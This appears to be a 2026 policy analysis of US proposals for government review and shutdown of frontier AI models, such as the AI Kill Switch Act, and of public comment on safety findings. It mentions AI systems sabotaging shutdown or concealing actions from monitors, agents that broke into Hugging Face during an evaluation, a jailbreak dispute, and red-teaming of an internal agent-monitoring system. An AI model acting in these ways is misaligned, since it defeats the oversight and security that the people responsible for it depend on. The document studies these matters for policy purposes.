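On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which Hecht, Barron and Teo (2026) describe in *AI* as a voluntary framework for government review of advanced models before release. It directed the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for benchmarking the models. Developers could submit a model up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

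The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asked who would have the final say if government testers and a developer disagreed about a model's safety. Under the order's text, the developer would, because submitting a model was optional and the order stated that it created no licensing requirement.

A test under the order could produce an individual safety finding, but the agencies could refuse records requests for classified results. They also had little legal reason to take comments on the benchmarks, because voluntary benchmarks bind nobody and section 553 exempts military functions, which would cover at least some of the NSA's work.

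The review was less voluntary in practice. Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of US companies and organizations that officials had vetted. OpenAI agreed, although it had not planned to restrict the models this way. Because this was a request, there was no order to publish or appeal.

Anthropic refused a similar request. In mid-June, Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary that Anthropic's Fable 5 model had a jailbreak, a way around its safeguards. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that a "narrow potential jailbreak" didn't justify removing them. The administration then imposed export controls on both models.

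The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals. But Anthropic said it couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time, so it shut off the models for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

Anthropic had a chance to argue its case before the controls took effect, but neither Roll Call nor Lau and colleagues mentions a hearing or a published technical finding. Roll Call took its account of the government's reasons from Anthropic. Four House members from both parties wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask what legal basis he had for the controls, which suggests the department had not adequately explained it.

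The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual statute for such controls, exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment, adjudication and judicial review. If the Commerce Department relied on the 2018 act, it owed Anthropic little formal procedure and did not owe the public any.

The standard for lifting the controls also seems to have changed during private negotiations. White House officials first told WIRED that Anthropic must guarantee that nobody could circumvent its safeguards, which security experts said might be impossible. On June 26, Commerce restored Mythos 5 to about 100 vetted US companies, federal agencies and national laboratories. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and by then Anthropic had blocked the particular jailbreak. Lutnick wrote that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if the company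 broke its commitments.

Outside security researchers might have helped determine how serious the jailbreak was, but they would have needed details that could also have helped attackers. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm and customer, was the only outsider known to have started a formal proceeding. It sued over the harm to its developers in Canada, but someone who thought the models should have stayed offline had no comparable claim.

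Dean Ball, who wrote most of the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, complained that the rules for getting a model approved kept changing and were "always a secret, even to the administration itself". The changing terms for Fable 5 support his complaint, though OpenAI had an interest in looser controls.

### Who would decide under the new proposals

Representative Ted Lieu's office has released the full text of the AI Kill Switch Act. Only press accounts describe Anthropic's draft bill. The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act have issued a one-page summary, and those of the SAFE AI Act have released an outline rather than a bill. "Not stated" in the table means that the summary, announcement or press account does not address the point, though a full text could.

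| Proposal | Who decides | On what finding | What the developer may contest | What the government must publish | Whether outsiders are heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" has occurred | The order, after it takes effect | General rules and voluntary standards, but not orders | On general rules only |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Presumably Commerce's request, in court | Not stated | Not stated |
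| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress for the pause, then a new agency | None for the pause; model reviews later | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, apart from an expert advisory board |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Not stated | "Serious and immediate danger" for emergency powers | "Due process", without details | Not stated | Not stated for individual findings |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

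Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require companies to be able to throttle or shut down their AI systems if the government required it. It would initially apply to companies that sell access to an AI system built with more than $100 million of computing and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

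The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of these covered incidents had occurred "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

- a system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a system did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage;
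- a system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a system pursued a goal that its developer or operator hadn't intended, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the power as covering a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower in one way, because it allows an order only after something has gone wrong. In the biological-weapons example, a finding that the new model could help an attacker would not be enough for an order, even if the safeguards were plainly inadequate.

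The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is also very broad. It doesn't require any harm, so it could cover common incidents in which an AI agent pursues something its operator didn't intend, such as deleting the wrong files. An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which would probably rule out a shutdown over deleted files but still leaves the Secretary a lot of discretion.

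Lieu said the Hugging Face hack showed the need for mandatory safeguards, but the bill might not cover it. The released text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the hack. OpenAI's agents had been taking part in an evaluation, so the company could argue that they were still in "structured testing", which the bill excepts but doesn't define. The Secretary could reply that a test stops being structured when the agents break into another company. The Secretary has the better argument, since the exception is presumably meant to let developers provoke bad behavior safely.

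#### What the company can contest

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order.

The bill doesn't give the company a hearing on the order itself, but the Secretary must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before fining a company for violating the emergency provisions, such as by ignoring an order. The fine could reach $20 million for each day of violation. An order also has no expiry date, unlike the provisional and final orders in the FRONTIER Act.

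#### What outsiders would learn

The company would have to notify its users and operators "to the extent practicable" about an order and how it might affect them. For a popular model, this would effectively make the order public. But users wouldn't necessarily learn what the system had done, and people outside the company might not learn of an order against a model used only internally.

The Secretary would have to send Congress a report identifying the company, the determination and the actions ordered. The bill sets no deadline for the report and doesn't require anyone to publish it.

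Nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from FOIA and from state, local and tribal records laws. The exemption doesn't cover the Secretary's own reasoning, so a reporter could request the order and the determination behind it. The department would probably redact much of the technical detail because it came from the company.

Outsiders could comment on two sets of general rules, one updating which companies and systems the Act covers and the other setting out the shutdown capability. Both would be due within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. Outsiders would have no right to comment on whether an incident occurred or how the Secretary should respond.

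Those comments could influence the graduated framework that the Secretary would have to consider, with measures such as slowing a system down or disabling one capability when there is evidence of a credible risk. Commenters could explain which measures would work and which might disrupt a hospital that relied on the system. Roll Call reported that CISA would also decide which incidents count, but the rulemaking clause lists only companies and technology, so commenters couldn't use the rulemaking to narrow the definition of loss of control or extend it to dangerous test results.

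### Anthropic's draft bill

Citing three people who knew of the effort, Politico reported on October 16 that Anthropic had been pitching a draft bill to lawmakers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays the main provisions. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the bill reflected proposals the company had published earlier in the year.

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a developer and its frontier models. The developer could pay the evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to report it to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

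Commerce could then ask a federal district judge in Washington to suspend the model. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

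The government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, so the company had a strong interest in requiring the government to go through a judge before suspending a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It probably would give the government less power to stop a model, but a court would probably make more of the dispute public than the FRONTIER Act's agency hearing would.

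### What the public would see of a court case

An agency can serve an order on a company without telling anyone else, unless a statute requires notice or publication. A civil case in a federal district court normally begins with a complaint on a public docket. Anyone can see who is suing whom, read most of the filings and attend the hearings. The federal rules require any injunction to state its reasons and terms.

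The FRONTIER Act doesn't require provisional orders, or the hearings about them, to be as open as court filings. In court, a party that wants to keep a filing secret usually has to ask the judge to seal it. Judges in Washington apply a test from United States v. Hubbard (1980), which weighs the public's need for the document against interests such as privacy, property and possible harm to the parties. A news organization can ask to join the case only to oppose secrecy.

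The most useful documents in a case about a dangerous model would still be the most likely to stay sealed. A judge would probably seal the evaluator's account of a jailbreak and the laboratory steps it exposed, and might close part of a hearing to discuss them. Judges can also review classified material without showing it to the public or, sometimes, to the other side. It is unclear from press accounts whether Anthropic's draft has its own secrecy rules. Congress could require sealing, as it does for whistleblower fraud suits, which stay sealed for at least 60 days after filing.

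A sealed filing can be harder to get later than a secret agency record. Courts aren't subject to FOIA, so a reporter would have to ask the judge to unseal the filing. Commerce would have its own copy, but the Supreme Court held in GTE Sylvania v. Consumers Union (1980) that an agency doesn't improperly withhold records when a court order bars it from releasing them.

Under the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, developers could also challenge orders in court, but only after the government had acted. Anthropic's draft would require the government to go to court first, so some public record might exist before the suspension. In an emergency, that record might exist only a few hours before, because the ordinary federal rules let a judge grant a temporary restraining order without hearing from the other side.

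Suppose an evaluator finds a reliable way around the safeguards on the model in the biological-weapons example. The evaluator tells Commerce, which files a case. Even if the exhibits are sealed, the outside biologist could find the case on the docket and learn that Commerce considers the safeguards inadequate. She could ask the judge to accept a friend-of-the-court brief explaining why the exposed steps would or wouldn't help a trained person.

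The judge could refuse her brief, or accept it and never respond to it. The chance to file a brief is weaker than the right to comment on a proposed rule, but she would know that a decision was coming and who would make it. If Commerce thought the evaluator was wrong and never filed in court, there would be no docket, no judge would review the evaluator's finding, and she might not know about it.

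#### Amodei's November outline

On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) offered "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to Anthropic, summarizes the plan as letting the government block training, internal use or release "subject to a defined administrative process". That sounds more like a decision by an agency than by the judge in the October draft, although a law could provide for both.

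According to the same summary, developers would have to disclose serious incidents publicly. They would share key sensitive material with evaluators or regulators but wouldn't necessarily publish it.

According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei also suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build more advanced ones. Outside experts could comment on the risk assessment in that time if they had access to it, but the published summaries don't mention outside comment during the wait. The wait would apply to AI research inside the company, not to commercial releases.

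The October draft would have preempted certain state laws, including California's. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) suggests that Amodei now opposes broad preemption. If Congress adopted that position, states could keep their publication requirements and perhaps add a right to comment.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced this bill on September 3. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* listed it in mid-September as not yet formally introduced. Crowell & Moring wrote in November that the sponsors had introduced it in both houses in September, possibly after the WLRN article.

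According to Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had "clear rules and model review processes". It would also permanently ban superintelligence, including systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks.

Congress would impose the pause on everyone without individual safety findings, so a developer couldn't end it by showing that its own model was safe. Similarly, the policy in *Bi-Metallic* applied to all Denver taxpayers, and the Constitution required no individual hearings.

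The agency's rules would normally go through notice and comment unless the bill said otherwise. Because development couldn't resume until the rules existed, each month spent answering comments could lengthen the pause. Developers would want the agency to hurry, while supporters of a longer pause would have reason to file long, detailed objections. The agency might try to issue temporary rules without comment, and its critics would probably sue.

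After the pause, the agency would review models, monitor them for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of those capabilities. An advisory board of AI experts would provide independent scientific and technical advice. The summary doesn't specify whether every model would need approval before release, whether the agency would publish its reviews, how the board's members would be chosen, or whether the public could address them.

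Someone would also have to decide whether a particular system was superintelligent. That finding could lead to the system's destruction, a "corporate death penalty" for its developer and up to 20 years in prison for the people responsible. A prison sentence would require a criminal case, with a trial in open court unless the defendant pleaded guilty. A developer would almost certainly also have a constitutional right to contest its model's destruction, though the summary describes no procedure for doing so.

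Experts disagree about what counts as human-level performance, so it would be hard to apply the definition in secret and keep the public's trust. Crowell & Moring describes different criteria from those in the sponsors' summary, including the ability to accelerate AI research and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. Those criteria are easier to test, but people could still disagree about whether a system had tried to avoid a shutdown during a test.

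#### Jayapal's charter proposal

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed a framework that would require federal approval before high-risk AI systems are released. Those systems would have to pass safety tests in isolated government facilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

The framework has not been introduced as a bill, but it includes two unusual provisions for outside scrutiny. Congress would have to approve the charter of any AI company worth at least $1 billion, and committees often hold public hearings before Congress acts. However, a charter would cover the whole company for 10 years, so a hearing might reveal little about its next model. Each company's board would also include a public-interest advocate, who might see a disputed safety finding before release but would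 have no stated duty to tell the public about it.

### Two proposals called the SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released the outline of their SAFE (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations) AI Act on November 19. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, set civil penalties for violations, and create an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

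The announcement promises "strong government oversight and due process" but doesn't name the official who would make an emergency decision or explain how a developer could contest it. Due process would normally protect the developer, not the biologist in the earlier examples.

Maloy said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work, and that companies should be able to show they had done the necessary work before systems "go into wide use". This could mean an independent assessment before release, which would give the public information earlier if the law also required publication. But it could equally mean a confidential assessment by a contractor, or an audit of the developer's general procedures.

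The sponsors say federal law would be a floor, so a state could presumably add stronger disclosure or comment requirements. They are still seeking input on the legislative text from "experts and safety leaders", and Beyer invited further feedback, so this is a good time to ask for a comment period on individual findings.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a different SAFE AI Act in July as part of a broader AI framework. According to Crowell & Moring, it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, lead a process to test and verify models, and it would prohibit software designed to bypass AI safety controls. They don't say in their summary whether a failed test could block a release, who could challenge a result or whether results would be published. The ban would need an exception for outside researchers, who often have to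 bypass a safeguard to show that it doesn't work.

### Prospects in the next Congress

None of these proposals had become law by late November, according to Tam, in *United States*, and the new Democratic majorities will need Republican support to pass one over the president's objections. Lau and colleagues' November roundup puts the majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need there, and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Trump opposes strict rules, so bills with sponsors from both parties, such as the AI Kill Switch Act and the House SAFE AI Act, seem to have better chances than the superintelligence ban. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker in January, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. Moran and Beyer will co-chair a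 new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen House members. In the Senate, Republican leader John Thune, Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican Ted Cruz were revising an older AI safety bill in September. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, will join the House in January with his own plan for independently verified safety standards.

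## The arguments over opening individual safety findings to the public

Developers, trade associations and safety groups have argued at length about what frontier developers should publish and who should audit them. They have said much less about whether outsiders should have a legal right to comment on an individual safety finding or speak at a hearing about it, so most of the arguments on those questions have to be inferred from the ones about publication and auditing.

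### What a published finding could give away

If the developer in the biological-weapons example published its full findings, readers would learn which laboratory steps its model helps with, which it gets wrong, and which prompts get past its safeguards. An attacker would then know where to start and what to look up elsewhere.

In a joint letter in September 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected even to SB 53's confidential summaries of internal-use risks, because criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the state's copies. They wrote that without "ironclad safeguards", the bill's transparency requirements "could unintentionally make us less safe". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced the letter in its analysis.

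The groups cited a passage from the California working group's report to support this, but it supports them less than they suggest. The working group thought developers could publish general details about risks without undermining security. It wanted specific vulnerabilities to go first to the people who could fix them, which is a reason to delay publishing a finding or to leave out some details, but not to withhold it entirely.

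A safety finding can be alarming without including dangerous details, but a version that is safe to publish may also lack the detail needed to check it. For example, the committee's analysis describes researchers who altered a drug-discovery system in 2022 to reward toxicity, and says the system generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents within six hours. The description doesn't name any molecules, and a chemist couldn't tell from it how many of the agents anyone could make.

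The trade groups also said that requiring developers to justify redactions is less effective than not requiring them to disclose sensitive information at all. This is true to a point, since even a note that a passage is missing reveals something. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that opponents were raising trade secrets mostly in Senator Wiener's office rather than in public, so their most detailed case may not be on record.

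A safety finding could contain secrets, such as how a filter works or how a company gets the best performance out of a model during testing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests high-level summaries to keep internal workflows private. It also raises a risk beyond any one company's profits. If developers reported how much computing power they gave to internal AI research, a sudden increase at one company could prompt its competitors to race.

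Publication might also make the findings worse. The same paper notes that developers may be reluctant to disclose stress-test results that point to weak safeguards. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* warns that staff may stop sharing evidence of risk inside the company because it could end up in a report that makes the company look bad.

Probably the best argument for confidentiality is that developers may look less hard for problems if they have to publish what they find. Redaction clauses don't address this, because they don't let a developer remove a result just because it is embarrassing. A law could require a minimum set of tests, as the FRONTIER Act's regulations might, but the developer would still decide how hard to look for problems beyond those tests.

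It's hard to say how large any of these dangers are. The trade groups gave no example of a published safety result that had helped an attacker, and Redwood presents its concern about internal secrecy as a prediction.

### What outside reviewers have found

There is better evidence that outsiders notice things developers miss. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use) for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. It argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both exceptional stealth and an awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini did not have both.

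Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, disputed the first step without using secret data. They pointed to a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in 2024, and to a bad code deployment that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Neither accident involved stealth, but a system with privileged access can do a lot of damage without it if ordinary controls fail.

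The reviewers also complained that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or made clear whether "internal deployment" meant all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. They thought DeepMind's tests only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked the dangerous abilities in real use.

These are the judgments of reviewers who set out to show that the system wasn't safe. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. Still, a public comment could catch a problem like an undefined term in the main claim.

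One objection to public comment is that few commenters could check the evidence. None of the trade groups quoted here raises it, but it is reasonable, because outsiders can't rerun tests on a model they don't have. The review partly answers this objection, because Barrett and colleagues couldn't rerun the tests either and still found gaps by reading the argument. The outside biologist could do the same if she could see which laboratory steps the developer had tested. She would need something closer to DeepMind's full document than to the summary that SB 53 requires.

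Other weaknesses can be found only from inside a developer. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, which public comment would almost certainly not have found. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) cite this pilot in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, where they argue that independent evaluators should work inside developers with access similar to an employee's.

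Inside access has limits too. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face hack at OpenAI, they couldn't query the model involved and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

### Who makes the cuts and who has to answer

SB 53 lets developers set their own safety standards and redact what they publish about the results, as the bill's supporters openly acknowledged. When her committee approved the bill, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said developers "will be defining their own safety protocols", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Wiener told a hearing that companies would "be able to redact those to protect trade secrets", according to a transcript from CalMatters.

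OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly allows the company to redact or summarize published results "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that is very pessimistic about advanced AI, wants developers to expose more of their reasoning. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* invites companies that consider the chance of catastrophe acceptably low to put numbers on that belief "where others can see and critique them". MIRI predicts that the reasoning would hold up badly, but nobody can test that prediction while the reasoning stays private.

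Redwood proposes that a company publish its redaction policy and have outside experts, publicly named and with no financial conflict, read the full text. The experts would say publicly whether the redactions followed the policy and whether they removed important evidence about risk. Charnock and colleagues similarly want the evaluator to keep editorial control and to tell readers if a redaction is material to the conclusions.

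Both ideas would fit into the existing designs without requiring anyone to publish dangerous details. The Illinois auditor already reads the unredacted documents, so the legislature would only have to require the auditor to publish a sentence or two about what was redacted, without letting the developer edit them.

Even a reviewer with full access may be reluctant to criticize a company that chooses and pays the reviewer. The final SB 53 amendments made this problem slightly worse by removing contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that this leaves outside red-teamers and auditors unprotected.

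Secrecy also leaves developers with a say that the public lacks. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the White House gave frontier labs its draft standards for voluntary model testing that July and took their feedback, but had released no public draft by the end of the month. Although those standards were general, the same imbalance would affect an individual finding. The developer can always explain its own tests, but in a confidential process, officials may hear from nobody who disagrees.

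Publishing the finding wouldn't fix this if nobody had to respond. OpenAI answered The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex under SB 53, but the law didn't require it to. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish a follow-up report listing the evaluator's recommendations they will adopt, and then report on their progress. That would be an improvement, but the developer would be answering its evaluator and could still ignore the biologist.

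### Thirty days to comment and thirty to reply

An obvious objection to public comment on findings is delay. The trade groups quoted here were arguing about other provisions and don't raise it. If a law gave outsiders 30 days to comment on a finding, gave the responsible official another 30 to reply, and barred release until the replies were public, the process could delay release by 60 days.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. By late June, roughly 140 days later, it had agreed to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers. A 60-day procedure would take up less than half of that time, but OpenAI's version numbers moved three steps during it. If OpenAI released a model at each step, the average gap was about 47 days, and the next model would be ready before the replies on the previous one appeared.

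The procedures can overlap, however. Here is what would happen to a developer that finishes a safety assessment every 47 days:

| Model | Finding published | Comments close | Replies published and release allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 60 |
| Second | Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 107 |
| Third | Day 94 | Day 124 | Day 154 |

Each model comes out 60 days later than it could have, but releases are still 47 days apart. The wait would therefore push back the developer's release schedule once and wouldn't slow its pace after that.

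A two-month wait still costs the developer sales, while competitors outside the law's reach don't have to wait. Customers who want to use the model to find flaws in their own software also go without it. The developer may keep improving its safeguards during those 60 days, so the law would have to specify which changes require a new finding. If every small fix restarted the wait, developers would have a reason to leave known problems unfixed.

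Commenters would also be busy, since one developer alone would have a comment period open for 30 of every 47 days. Barrett and colleagues had six reviewers who each worked about one day a week for three months, or around four person-months in total. Working full-time, the same team could in principle finish in about three weeks, but few experts can set aside their other work for that long, and the bills provide no money to pay them. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a faster review is possible.

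A comment period doesn't have to delay a release. Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would undergo an independent assessment at least every six months. A 60-day comment procedure would take about a third of that time, and the next assessment could address any errors commenters found. S.5616 allowed 90 days for a government review, so the comment procedure could have fit within that period. In an emergency, officials could issue an order first and take comments before renewing it.

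Redaction and a deadline would therefore answer most of the delay objection for periodic assessments, but only part of it when a release has to wait. They would answer the security objection for a finding's general conclusion and reasoning, but the biologist would still need controlled access to the unredacted text to dispute the dangerous laboratory steps themselves. Neither measure would stop a developer from avoiding tests that might embarrass it.

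### NetChoice's objection and Fathom's alternative

Some companies object to disclosure even at stages that don't involve the public. NetChoice, a technology trade association, welcomed the June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act but wanted changes to its "aggressive auditing regime and data sharing requirements", which it said could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records at risk.

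The draft kept individual audit reports confidential, so the objection was presumably about what auditors and officials would see. An auditor who works for several developers could pass ideas from one to another, even unintentionally. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators on site, limiting what they can take away, and using contracts with cooling-off periods. Illinois lets developers require on-site reading for the same reason. These precautions seem adequate for an auditor's visit, but they don't protect a copy of the report on a government server.

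In its May testimony on Illinois's SB 315, NetChoice (2026) raised a more basic objection that frontier safety audits had no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods. It argued that companies would face penalties for failing to do something impossible and that the audits would be "theater". It asked lawmakers to drop the audit requirement or at least to study first whether anyone could meet it.

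NetChoice was right that the field is immature, and METR's three-week pilot with one person doesn't prove that firms can audit every large developer each year. But the claim that such audits are impossible goes too far for the law Illinois enacted, because much of that audit compares what a developer did with what it promised in its own framework. The lack of settled methods also supports more openness than NetChoice wants, because it gives outside experts more reason to examine the methods an auditor chose.

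Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes the independent verification model, proposes a middle option between confidential self-assessment and public review. It supports the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers because they would compete, keep improving their testing methods, and risk losing their licenses if their work proved unreliable in practice. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes too fast for fixed rules.

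This plan deals well with secrecy and expertise. A verifier can read material that would be dangerous to publish, and paying it is more realistic than expecting six volunteers to give a month of their time. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a safety group, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) that not relying on such verifiers was riskier than relying on them.

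Competition among verifiers is the weakness, because developers could pick the most forgiving one. The threat of losing a license helps only if the government discovers bad work, which takes skilled staff. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told the same newspaper that without federal workers to enforce the June draft, "it's just words on paper". Public comments on published assessments could help a small office decide which verifiers to check, though neither Branch nor Fathom proposes this.

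Fathom thanked the bill's sponsors for publishing a draft, "inviting scrutiny" and making improvements. It also wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, instead of acting only when a catastrophe is imminent. An outsider's comment would be most useful at that early stage, because there would still be time to run another test.

### Whether panels, attorneys general or Congress could do the same work

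The FRONTIER Act's expert panels come closest to providing the access that ordinary commenters lack, because their members could plausibly get clearances and read unredacted tests. But the panels advise on verifiers' licenses, and a panel chosen by the regulator may not include the person who knows that a particular experiment is easier than it looks. Congress could ask the panels to review model assessments as well, and to publish answers to the main points that outsiders send them. That would be a reasonable compromise for biological risks, where most of the details that would help commenters would also be dangerous to publish.

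State attorneys general can sue or, under the FRONTIER Act, ask for a review of some redactions. Most are elected, so they have some reason to listen to residents. But they mainly need to know whether a company broke the law, and the biologist's objection may be purely scientific.

Reports to Congress usually arrive too late to affect a release, and the annual ones generally leave out names. Hearings can be more useful. California's emergency office explained its conclusion about the Hugging Face hack because legislators asked about it in public. But lawmakers choose which findings to examine, and they will probably spend their time on famous incidents rather than on something like a doubtful biology test on an unreleased model.

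A right to a public hearing on every finding would go too far the other way. A witness can't take back a dangerous detail, whereas an official can check a written comment before posting it. Hearings are better for follow-up questions, which matter when a developer's written answer is evasive. An agency could take written comments on most findings and hold a hearing only when those comments raise a serious dispute, with a closed session for any dangerous details.
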